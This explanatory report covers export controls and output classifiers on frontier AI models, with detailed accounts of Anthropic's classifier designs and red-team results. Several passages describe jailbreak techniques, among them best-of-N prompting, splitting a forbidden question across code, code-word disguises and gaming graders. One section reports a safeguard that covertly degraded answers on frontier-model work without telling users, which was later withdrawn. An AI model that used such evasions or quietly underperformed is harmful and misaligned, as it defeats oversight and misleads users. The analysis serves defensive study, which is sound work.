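# Export Controls and Output Classifiers on Frontier AI Models

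## What can be restricted, and at what point?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. The strongest can write software, help design drugs and find security flaws in code that people have relied on for years. Some of those abilities would also help a criminal or a hostile state, so the companies that build the models limit what users can get from them, and governments, especially the United States, use export law to limit who can have the technology.

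A restriction can act at four points:

- the chips that a developer needs to train or run a model;
- the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which let whoever holds them run it;
- access to a hosted model, one that runs on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, so that users send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights;
- the single request and the answer to it.

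Each step down that list makes the restriction more precise and leaves more of it to the developer. Much of the public evidence on hosted access and single requests comes from Anthropic, the US company behind the Claude models. Anthropic has an interest in its safeguards looking good.

### A flaw in wolfSSL

A flaw in wolfSSL can be followed through all four points. wolfSSL is an open-source library, code that other programs include, for handling encrypted connections. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that billions of devices use it. When one of these devices connects to a bank, the bank's server sends a certificate, a small file that a trusted authority has digitally signed to confirm that the server belongs to the bank. The signature covers a digest, a short fingerprint computed from the file. Digests must have a minimum length because a shorter one is easier to match with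 a forged file. wolfSSL did not check the length, so it accepted signatures over digests shorter than US standards allow.

Such a missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that could let an attacker in. An exploit is code or a procedure that uses a vulnerability to make software do what its owner did not intend. Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had kept from general release, found the vulnerability and built an exploit for it. The exploit forged certificates that would let an attacker run a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic reported the flaw, and the wolfSSL developers fixed it in version 5.9.1 on April 8, 2026, according to the release notice carried by Openwall (2026). MITRE's official entry, *CVE-2026-5194* (2026), rates the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10 and lists no known exploitation as of April 21.

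### Chips

Governments restrict exports through licences, which give official permission to send a given item to a given recipient. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which civilian goods, software and technology need a licence under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). BIS usually writes rules that apply to everyone, but it can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without a public rule. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's country, and is called a deemed export. Until June 2026, export controls on AI applied almost entirely to chips (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

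Advanced AI chips need a licence worldwide, but in December 2025 President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, with 25 percent going to the US government. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing such applications case by case, according to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026). Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* explains that since November 2023, companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, or in another country on the same restricted list, have needed a licence even for a data centre elsewhere.

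Chip export licences restrict general-purpose hardware long before anyone misuses a model. The same processor can search code for flaws or run a translation service. Denying a licence may slow a foreign laboratory that wants to build its own equivalent of Mythos Preview, but it doesn't affect chips that have already shipped or people who use a laptop to reach a model on someone else's server. An attacker doesn't need an advanced chip to forge a certificate that an unpatched copy of wolfSSL would accept if they can use a model that can build the exploit.

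### Model weights

Weights are files, which the developer protects with security controls on its own systems. A government can add a licence requirement, as the Biden administration did in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule required a licence worldwide for closed weights, meaning weights that the developer has not published. Accounts of the rule's rescission differ. Rozenshtein writes that Trump rescinded it immediately on retaking office. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, which discusses the later H200 rule, says that BIS announced the rescission in May 2025 but had still not formally carried it out, so the text remained in the EAR.

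No rule can recover a model's weights once someone has copied them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model or steals closed weights can run the model without an account check or filter. A hosted model's weights stay on the developer's servers, so a control on weights does not affect ordinary users. Rozenshtein notes that, under the deemed-export rule, it would instead restrict the developer's own employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. Some of them may be the researchers who would fix whatever worried the government.

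In the wolfSSL case, the model produced a description of a flaw and working code while its weights stayed in place. Restrictions on the weights do not control either output.

### Access to a hosted model

The developer and any cloud company that resells the model decide who can use it. The developer can limit access to chosen customers, ask for identity documents, or exclude whole countries.

Limiting who could use Mythos Preview helped the wolfSSL library more than any other restriction. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the model only to selected partners, about 50 at first, through Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that build or maintain critical software. wolfSSL's developers released their fix before the public had access to the model. That head start lasts only until another company offers a comparable model, and the restriction also denies the model to defenders outside the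 programme.

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released a successor in two forms, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and Claude Mythos 5 for Glasswing partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) states that both have the same underlying weights. They differ in their safeguards, meaning all of a developer's measures against misuse: training the model to refuse, filters on requests and answers, account checks and later review. Fable 5 has extra safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, some of which Anthropic lifts on Mythos 5. Later versions keep this arrangement, including the current pair in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

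Organisations can now apply for Mythos through what the industry calls trusted access, in which vetted users get a model with some safeguards lifted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers. Anthropic alone decides on applications for the lower two. It reviews applications for the highest tier, which is for teams that test systems such as power grids, with the US government.

A developer can restrict accounts only by what it knows about its customers. When a US order in June 2026 barred foreign nationals from both models, Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut out every user, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). A rival with an account in good standing can also copy some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights, by collecting the model's answers in bulk and training another model on them. This is called distillation.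 Anthropic says it has identified large-scale distillation attempts on Claude by developers in authoritarian countries.

### Single requests and outputs

In the narrowest form of restriction, the developer gives a user access to the model but blocks particular uses. The main tool is the classifier, a separate and usually smaller AI system that rates whether a request or an answer is harmful and can block it. Flagged requests to Fable 5 are usually answered by an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of being refused, and the user is notified.

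Classifiers sometimes block harmless requests or answers, errors known as false positives, and sometimes let harmful ones through. Anthropic accepts many false positives because it sets a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose so that fewer harmful ones get through.

Errors in the other direction can be accidents, or a user can cause them with a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Anthropic distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which reach only into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unblock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unblock a whole class of dangerous behaviours. A report that somebody has "jailbroken" a model therefore means little unless the reader knows which kind of jailbreak it was.

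Output classifiers leave a model's abilities in its weights, as Fable 5 and Mythos 5 clearly show. According to Anthropic, Fable 5 scores nearly the same as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers trigger and the older model takes over; without those safeguards, the same weights score far higher. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, quoted in SC Media's *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public*, called such protections "speed bumps rather than barricades", useful for slowing attackers but unlikely to stop those with time and money. The protections also have no effect on models that other companies serve without them.

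For wolfSSL, this is the only one of the four points where a restriction could separate the repair from the attack. A developer could let a model add the missing length check but block it from forging the bank's certificate. Whether that works depends on how different the two requests are.

### Why cybersecurity is the hardest case

Noticing that wolfSSL skips a check, showing that it will accept a digest that is too short, and forging a certificate are three stages of the same work. The ability to do this work is called dual use because it serves both protective and harmful ends. Biology has the same problem, and Anthropic chose a blunt solution by sending most of Fable 5's biology and chemistry requests to the older model. An equally blunt restriction in cybersecurity would disrupt much ordinary programming, which routinely involves writing secure code and fixing bugs.

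The middle stage, demonstration, is the hardest to restrict because defenders can hardly do without it. They reproduce a flaw to confirm that it is real, but reproducing it is also the first step toward an exploit. Mythos Preview rated thousands of its finds in open-source software as high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 of them. Anthropic reports that about 91 percent were real flaws, but only 62 percent deserved the high or critical rating. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked the company to slow down.

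Tests that grade each stage separately give some idea of where the strongest models stand out. In one that Anthropic built, a model looks for a flaw in fully patched open-source software and pushes it as far as it can, from a mere crash up to taking control of what the program does next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, gives these results, alongside a second test in which the model receives known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine and has to turn them into working exploits:

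| Anthropic's own tests | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-source software: a crash or better | 78.7% of trials | 79.4% of trials |
| Open-source software: full control | 17 targets | 4 targets |
| Firefox engine: working exploit | 245 of 250 trials | 131 of 250 trials |

The Firefox test leaves out the browser's sandbox and some other defences, so its figures overstate the danger to a real user. Even so, the stronger model's lead is almost entirely in exploiting flaws, which supports blocking exploits and leaving the search for flaws mostly unrestricted. Counting crashes, however, misses flaws that don't cause them, such as the one in wolfSSL, which made the library accept a certificate it should have rejected. A strong model may well be better at finding such subtle flaws, and this test would not detect that lead.

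Anthropic published its own division of the scale after Fable 5 returned to service in July 2026:

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Secure coding, patching a known flaw, analysing logs | Allow; any block is a false positive |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models or tools can find | Allow many, block a large fraction as safety margin |
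| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems), building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Block, until the company can better limit access to known good actors |
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |

High-risk dual use is the difficult category. Security professionals do this work every day, and whether it is legitimate depends on who is asking and with whose permission. A classifier has only the text of the conversation, so it cannot verify that the client has agreed, and a thief can falsely claim so.

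Developers look for substitutes for the missing context. Since Fable 5.1, Anthropic has allowed searches for flaws in source code, which programmers write, but blocked them in compiled binaries, the machine-readable form that customers receive. A program's maintainers have its source code, while an attacker often has only the binary. The distinction is a sensible but imperfect way to guess who is asking. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to examine a binary, and attackers can also read the source code of open-source software such as wolfSSL.

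A request's place on the scale can also change over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been serious if it had led a model to find the flaw before any other tool could. Today the same output adds nothing to an attacker's abilities, because every scanner detects the flaw.

wolfSSL's flaw has moved only part of the way. By Anthropic's categories, explaining it or patching it is now benign. Building the certificate forger is still exploit development, and the published fix shows an attacker exactly which check was missing. Affected devices stay open to the forgery until someone installs the update.

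## How do classifiers block exploit-related outputs?

Anthropic first built its classifiers to keep models from helping people make weapons, and later adapted them to software exploits. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes the original design, which covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a version that needs less compute and is harder to evade, also tested on weapons questions. Nearly all the researchers on both papers work at Anthropic. The company describes Fable 5's cyber classifiers in only a few paragraphs and says it modelled them on this research, so the two papers are the best guide to how they work.

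### From written rules to a blocked answer

Anthropic starts by writing a constitution, a list in ordinary English of the kinds of content a classifier should block or allow. (Anthropic also uses the word for a separate document that shapes Claude's character.) The constitution for chemical weapons prohibits help with acquiring, purifying or mass-producing restricted chemicals, but allows lists of common medications and explanations of high-school chemistry. Sharma and colleagues call the allowed list essential for limiting needless refusals. Without it, a classifier could easily learn to block harmless chemistry too.

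The published rules for cybersecurity are the four categories, which range from prohibited to benign. Anthropic lists specific activities under these categories. Compromising a certificate authority, which vouches for websites such as a bank's, is prohibited. Testing the protocols that wolfSSL implements counts as low-risk dual use if the purpose is research. Taking malware apart to see how it works is benign. The cyber classifiers don't cover fraud or cheating in games.

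Anthropic next turns the rules into training examples, using a "helpful-only" model that follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse. This model writes requests covering every category on both lists, then writes harmful and harmless answers to them. A second model removes accidental refusals. Software then translates and paraphrases the examples and inserts them into known jailbreaks, so that the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. The helpful-only model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones. The researchers add harmless conversations collected from contractors.

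The researchers use these examples to fine-tune (train further) two language models as classifiers. One judges the user's request before the main model answers. It blocks harmful questions and attempts to agree on a code with the model, because a classifier that receives only the answer might fail to recognize a harmful answer written in code.

The other classifier scores the answer as the main model writes it. Language models produce text in tokens, pieces about as long as a word or shorter. After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer. Users can therefore read an answer as it appears instead of waiting for a check at the end.

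This makes the classifier's job harder, because it has to judge a whole answer from its opening. An answer that ends in a certificate forger might begin with the same explanation of digital signatures as a textbook. Nor can the system take back text that the user has already read, or restart an answer that it wrongly cut off. Sharma and colleagues built this into the training. At first the classifier's estimate at each token counts separately. Training then gradually shifts to the highest estimate so far:

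score at token *t* = the largest estimated probability of harm at any token up to *t*

One confident false alarm early in a harmless answer now makes the score wrong for everything after it, as it would in real use. The classifier learns to give a high score only when there is good evidence about the whole answer.

A lower threshold catches more harmful answers but also blocks more harmless ones, so someone has to choose where to set it. Sharma and colleagues first set limits on false positives, then searched for the pair of thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, they allowed the classifiers to wrongly block at most 5 percent of single questions. For longer conversations, the limit was an extra 0.5 percent.

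### What the 2025 tests measured

The 2025 paper's best-known results come from two different systems. People attacked an early prototype for thousands of hours, while the low refusal rate comes from a later version, which the researchers assessed with automated tests.

To test the prototype, Anthropic worked with HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws. It invited 405 people, about 183 of whom actively took part, and offered up to $15,000 for a single jailbreak that would get answers to ten weapons questions. A grading model compared each answer with those of a model without safeguards, and an answer passed if it scored at least half as many points. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on red-teaming (authorised attacks), with a plausible range of 3,242 to 7,417. None of the 113 reports they submitted passed on all ten questions. Under a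 stricter standard, which required about as much detail as the unguarded model gave, the best participant answered six questions across all of their reports.

That is a good result for the defence, but the prototype also refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Refusing that much should make a system hard to get past. The strongest attackers mostly exploited the grading, either by padding answers until they matched enough items on the checklist or by rewording a question until it was nearly harmless. One apparent universal jailbreak depended on a bug that let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic fixes such bugs separately from the classifier, but attackers can exploit a flaw in either.

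The later version used smaller classifiers and covered only chemical weapons. Its test set included 5,681 jailbreak attempts built from techniques the researchers had kept out of the training data. Jailbreaks succeeded 86 percent of the time against the model alone and less than 5 percent with the classifiers. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, the classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. They also added 23.7 percent to the cost of running the model. False positives were more noticeable on chemistry questions.

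Even with an error rate that low, most blocks can be mistakes, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful. A classifier that catches 95 percent of those and wrongly blocks 0.38 percent of the rest will block 95 harmful requests and about 3,800 harmless ones.

### Judging the request and the answer together

Attackers learned to exploit the split between a classifier that checks requests and one that checks answers. They could scatter a forbidden question across several functions in a program and ask the model to reassemble it, so that no single fragment looked harmful to the request classifier. They could also have the model call dangerous chemicals "food flavorings", so that the answer classifier received something like a recipe.

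Such tricks usually make the model less capable. Cunningham and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions, and it answered 74.2 percent correctly. Its score fell to 32.3 percent under one attack and 49 percent under another. The large difference between the two attacks worried them because it suggested that attackers could find other disguises that weaken the model even less.

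The remedy was an exchange classifier, which receives the request and the answer together. It first judges the request, then keeps checking the answer as the model writes it. An answer about food flavourings looks much more suspicious when it is read alongside the instruction to use that phrase.

In a new round of red-teaming with eight weapons questions, the researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got adequate answers to more than five. They found 13 in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. Four of the 13 worked on all eight questions, and the attackers reported spending an average of 27 hours on them. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours. However, the exchange classifier cost 50 percent more to run because a larger model had to check every answer.

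### A cheap check first

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running the expensive classifier on all of them is wasteful. Cunningham and colleagues put a cheaper check in front of it. The cheap check screens everything and passes on only what looks suspicious. Its false alarms cost computing time but don't cause refusals, so the researchers could make it very sensitive. The average cost is then:

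cost per exchange = cost of the cheap check + (share escalated × cost of the strong check)

Suppose checking all traffic with the strong classifier takes 100 units of compute. In the researchers' first attempt, a separate, lighter classifier checked all traffic first, using about a third as much compute, and escalated about 10 percent of it to the strong classifier. The total was about 33 + (0.10 × 100) = 43 units, less than half of what the strong classifier would use alone. The lighter classifier used 33 of those 43 units, which is a lot for a check meant to save compute.

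The final design replaced it with a probe, a simple formula applied to the main model's activations, which are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Since the model has to compute them anyway, the probe only needs to multiply each by a learned weight and add up the results. For one mid-sized open-weight model, the researchers estimate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The first term of the compute formula is therefore close to zero, and the total depends almost entirely on how much traffic the probe escalates. At 5.5 percent, the total is about 0 + (0.055 × 100) = 5.5 units, roughly an eighth of the previous 43. The paper reports the same eightfold reduction.

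A probe that scores every token could easily react to a single alarming word. The researchers therefore trained it on scores averaged over 16 tokens at a time, so that only a run of suspicious tokens triggers it. Ordinary training would also teach the probe to give high scores to the harmless opening of a harmful exchange, because the label covers the whole exchange. To prevent this, the researchers gave most of the training weight to the tokens the probe already scored as most likely to be harmful, so it can still score a harmless opening as harmless.

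When the probe escalates an exchange to the strong classifier, the system combines their raw scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. The combination works better than either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes. A plausible reason is that the main model has to understand a request to answer it, so a disguise that fools an outside classifier may not hide the request in the model's activations.

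The four designs compare as follows in the tests by Cunningham and colleagues:

| Design | Computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities per 1,000 attack queries | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 (13 found) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 (2 found) | 0.038% |
| Cheaper classifier, then exchange classifier | 27.8 | 0.0088 (5 found) | 0.036% |
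| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 (1 found) | 0.050% |

The large cost saving is easy to believe, but the security ranking is much less certain because the last three rows rest on two, five and one successful attacks. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final design and made about 198,000 attempts, but found no jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. Such programmes don't always attract the best attackers, however. Expert testers outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the design in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

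Cunningham and colleagues compare their final design's refusal rate of 0.05 percent, measured on a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, with the 0.38 percent in the 2025 paper. The new architecture explains little of that drop, because their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 percent. The final design also refused slightly more than the two designs before it.

### Adapting the method to exploits

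Fable 5's cyber classifiers have the same two stages. According to Anthropic's system card, a probe screens all traffic and escalates suspicious exchanges to a separate language model, which decides together with the probe whether to block. The training data differ from those in the 2025 paper. Anthropic started with exchanges that broke its cyber rules, altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that worried it most, and kept adding attacks generated by automated red-teamers. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks, in which the model runs commands and reacts to the results, because it sees these as the main route to widespread abuse.

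Classifiers may have little to block early in an attack on a program, because the agent starts by reading code and running tests, as a maintainer would. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on a set of exploit-building exercises, the classifiers flagged nearly every attempt, but only after an average of 27 turns.

The case for concentrating on universal jailbreaks also applies only partly to software exploits. Making a chemical weapon takes many steps, and a novice can't tell a correct instruction from a wrong one. Sharma and colleagues used a simplified model in which an attacker as good as their best participant has a 60 percent chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. If a process has ten steps and partial answers are useless, the attacker's chance of completing it is 0.6 to the tenth power, or about 0.6 percent. With software, anyone can run an exploit against a test copy of the program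 and ask again if it fails. One narrow success may also be enough, as with the forger that Mythos Preview built for wolfSSL, which attacked a single flaw.

### What Fable 5 does after a block

Fable 5 launched with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation attempts, and frontier model development. The older classifiers for chemical and biological weapons stayed in place.

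What happens after a block depends on how someone is using the model. Anthropic's own apps automatically switched to Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get no fallback by default. Their program receives an error that includes the category of refusal, and they can resend the request to another model or have Anthropic do so automatically. An unattended agent can therefore stop halfway through a job if its developer hasn't planned for blocks.

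Fallback makes false positives less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer from a good model. It also makes the safety of a block depend on the fallback model. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Opus 4.8 built a working exploit in 8.8 percent of trials. Opus 5, which had taken over as the fallback for biology by August, did so in just over half. Anthropic has to give each new Opus model its own cyber safeguards, or Fable 5's classifiers would soon redirect attackers to a model that could help them.

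The safety margin determines how often this happens. For the 2025 paper, the researchers limited false positives first and then looked for the best security. For Fable 5, Anthropic prioritized coverage so that it could release the model sooner, and accepted more false positives. A request now has to look very clearly safe to get through. A request to probe how an encryption library handles certificates may have an ordinary purpose, but it resembles the start of an attack closely enough to fall within the margin. Anthropic argues that the margin also protects against many jailbreaks, because a trick that moves the boundary slightly will unblock only requests that were probably harmless anyway.

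Anthropic can shrink the margin by revising the classifier's rules. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how it did this in August. Staff rewrote the biology constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail and asked experts for comments. They then generated new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous and dual-use research. Questions about lab results or school biology now mostly go through, while virology and molecular design still trigger the fallback. The better rules and examples helped the classifier tell harmless requests from dangerous ones, whereas raising the threshold would have let through more of both.

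### Other safeguards and the 30-day record

Anthropic does not expect its classifiers and refusal training to stop every jailbreak, so it also looks for misuse afterwards. Its stated goal is to make the remaining jailbreaks slow and expensive enough that it can notice and stop them before anyone uses them on a large scale.

In a method called best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a prompt in the hope that one works. If a classifier catches each version 99 percent of the time and the versions are independent, 300 attempts give the attacker about a 95 percent chance of getting at least one through. Real versions resemble one another, so the true chance is lower. The resemblance also makes the attack easy to spot, but only if someone has kept the earlier prompts.

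Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives this kind of attack as a reason for keeping all prompts and answers from the Fable and Mythos models for 30 days. The policy took effect when Fable 5 was released on June 9, 2026. It affected businesses that had arranged for Anthropic to keep nothing, some of them because of privacy rules. Consumer accounts saw no change because Anthropic already stored their conversations. Etay Maor of Cato Networks told SC Media that organisations in regulated industries should find out exactly what Anthropic keeps before using these models for sensitive work.

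Automated systems scan the stored conversations. By default no employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated system flags it. A log that the reviewers can't alter records every access. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless they have been flagged or the law requires it to keep them, and it has promised not to train new Claude models on them.

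The policy has since loosened for some customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which now includes the November models Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, describes a temporary option for eligible businesses to use the Fable models without retention in their own internal applications. Anthropic intends to replace this option with a service called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. The classifiers still check these customers' requests as they arrive, but until the new service is in place, Anthropic gives up some of its ability to look back across many requests, presumably because it considers these customers less likely to attack.

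### Limits on building frontier models

Fable 5 also restricts help with building competing frontier models, but at launch this restriction worked differently. If a user asked for help with, say, the software that spreads a model's training over thousands of chips, Fable 5 still answered, but its answers were deliberately worse and the user wasn't told. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic.

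The Anthropic system card no longer contains the original description of the safeguard. Its changelog entry for June 11, two days after the release, records that Anthropic had changed the safeguard and rewritten the text to match. Some of the history remains in a chapter on model welfare, Anthropic's research into whether models might have interests of their own. Anthropic explains there that the first version of the safeguard altered Claude's capabilities while the model was running. Early prototypes had caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of what Anthropic calls apparent distress, but the launched version did not increase those signs.

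In a statement that Simon Willison, a software developer, reproduced on his blog, Anthropic said it hid the restriction because users can probe a visible safeguard, so a visible one must be robust, and that takes time to build. It said a hidden one could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Users can also probe the cyber classifiers, since an attacker learns from each fallback notice that the last attempt failed.

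But when a restriction is hidden, a researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the task was too hard or the safeguard misfired, and so can't report a false positive. Outsiders who measure the model's abilities might also get wrong results without knowing it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* quotes the AI researcher Nathan Lambert, who called a model "categorically misaligned" if it becomes less intelligent without telling him.

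Anthropic backed down on June 10, apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". It now sends flagged requests to an Opus model and shows users that it has done so, as it does with cybersecurity requests. Developers' programs also receive a reason for the refusal.

The restriction itself remains. Anthropic's terms already forbid customers to build competing models with Claude, but the company argues that it needs a technical block to stop those most willing to break the terms. It worries that other developers could use Fable 5 to build equally dangerous systems without equally strong safeguards. It also has an obvious commercial interest in slowing its competitors, and its own staff use Mythos 5 for AI research. Willison would prefer Anthropic to drop the category entirely. Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed reversing the restriction in a post quoted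 by Fortune (2026). He argued that the laboratory with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, and that everyone else should have access.

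## How well do the classifiers stop misuse?

Anthropic tests classifiers separately for coverage, which is whether they catch harmful requests made openly, and robustness, which is whether they still catch the same requests in disguise. Its evidence on coverage is strong. Nearly all the evidence on robustness consists of failed attacks, and what a failed attack proves depends on who made it, how long they had and what they were trying to get.

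### Requests that nobody disguises

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it tested the model on offensive cyber tasks without trying to evade the safeguards. The tasks covered building exploits and what the company calls agentic hacking, in which the model carries out several stages of an attack, such as scouting a network and moving from one machine to another. Fable 5 made no progress on these tasks.

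For that test, Anthropic set Fable 5 to stop when blocked instead of falling back to Opus 4.8, so the result measures the classifiers alone.

In September, Anthropic tested Fable 5.1's classifiers on examples from both categories they should block for the general public, the prohibited category and high-risk dual use. The classifiers flagged all the harmful examples. That is reassuring, but the test can't show whether a later version is better, because the score can't go any higher.

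Anthropic also built a test from real traffic to check whether the classifiers block searches for flaws in compiled binaries but allow them in source code. The safeguards on Claude Sonnet 5, another of its models, missed some of the binary cases, so the test can at least expose a weak classifier. However, Anthropic drew the sample only from conversations that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the test leaves out any that the probes missed.

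The model's training to refuse harmful requests backs up the classifiers, but this barrier is slightly weaker in Fable 5.1 than in Fable 5. Anthropic sent Fable 5.1 harmful requests from 16 policy areas in seven languages, with the production classifiers off and no standing instructions. It responded harmlessly to 94.67 percent of them, compared with 96.94 percent for Fable 5 and 96.34 percent for Opus 5. Questions about illegal drugs explain most of the shortfall against Opus 5, so the figure is a poor guide to how the model handles hacking requests.

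Anthropic's automated audit found that the underlying model shared by Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 goes along with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. It also more readily accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify. In cybersecurity, such a claim might be "My client has agreed to this test." If the model is easier to persuade, preventing misuse depends more on the classifiers.

### Attacks on Fable 5

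Before the June launch, outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's classifiers in a bug bounty, a programme that pays people for the flaws they find. Anthropic reports that they found no universal jailbreak. A little arithmetic shows how much that rules out. Suppose that testers of a given skill find universal jailbreaks at a steady average rate of *r* per hour. Their chance of finding none in *T* hours is:

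P(none in *T* hours) = e^(−*rT*)

For 1,000 hours, this chance drops to 5 percent when *r* is about 0.003, or one jailbreak every 333 hours. The bounty is therefore good evidence against jailbreaks that bounty hunters would find faster than that, and weak evidence against slower ones. It is evidence only about bounty hunters, and a criminal group with a dedicated team could have a much higher *r* than the average bounty hunter.

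The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the government body that tests AI models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first round of testing. It got further than the other outside organisations that Anthropic engaged, which had found no universal jailbreak that worked on long agentic tasks. UK AISI's partial result deserves more weight than its modest wording suggests, because real attackers aren't limited to a fixed testing period.

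Another outside partner, which Anthropic does not name, tried single requests for help with planning a cyberattack, developing an exploit or hiding an attack from security software. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful ones. The partner then repeated the requests using 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, which also failed, and rated Fable 5 the most robust model it had tested, ahead of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Someone who copies a jailbreak from the internet will probably fail. But developers can train a classifier on public jailbreaks in advance, and a single request is much easier to judge than a long session in which a model runs commands and reacts to the results.

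Anthropic also tested Fable 5 with an automated red-teamer, which had 400 turns to complete a short offensive task and could rewind the conversation whenever it was blocked. Fable 5 resisted better than Anthropic's earlier public models. The company concedes that most of the tasks are simple, some no harder than encrypting files on a remote server, and do not represent real cyber operations. Anthropic had not yet seen anyone jailbreak the production system on more complex and realistic tasks.

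Simple tasks make the test harder for the defence in one respect, because a short job gives the classifiers few chances to detect misuse. An attacker's success is also less alarming on these tasks, since many people have innocent reasons to encrypt files and weaker models can do it too. We can't infer from either point how well the classifiers would work against a patient attacker on a two-day operation.

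All these results concern broad attacks, and a narrow jailbreak can still cause trouble. The bypass that led to the US order of June 2026 unblocked only routine defensive work, according to Anthropic. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that a classifier trained in response now blocks the bypass "in over 99% of cases". That figure applies to one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block new ones.

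### The September tests of Fable 5.1

For Fable 5.1, Anthropic revised its automated attack. A helpful-only model plays the attacker and may call Fable 5.1 up to 400 times. Each task sets a concrete goal in a sealed test environment, and a program checks whether the attacker has reached the goal. The goals include holding files to ransom, stealing data, exploiting known vulnerabilities such as Log4Shell, and making a program copy itself to other machines. Anthropic removed two tasks, added seven, and gave each model eight runs. It found Fable 5.1 about as robust as Fable 5.

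A program checks whether the attack encrypted the files. This avoids a weakness of the 2025 weapons test, in which the strongest participants padded their answers to satisfy a grading model. However, the attacker is one of Anthropic's own models, so the test can find only attacks that model can come up with.

Three outside firms also attacked Fable 5.1:

| Tester | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
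| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests, trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone and no universal jailbreak; 11 possible breaks |
| 10a Labs | Over 6,700 automated and manual prompts | Nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan, code | An automated attacker on 24 files, each with a known vulnerability | Flaws identified and some demonstrated; no working exploit |
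| Gray Swan, questions | The same attacker on 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions | Useful information on 2 dual-use questions and no harmful ones |

Most of the requests were variations on a few tasks, so they don't amount to thousands of independent trials, and hours are a better measure of effort. By the formula above, 74 hours without a universal jailbreak is good evidence only that there isn't one that such a team would find within about 25 hours on average. In the weapons tests by Cunningham and colleagues, the only attack on the exchange classifier that worked on every question took 100 hours.

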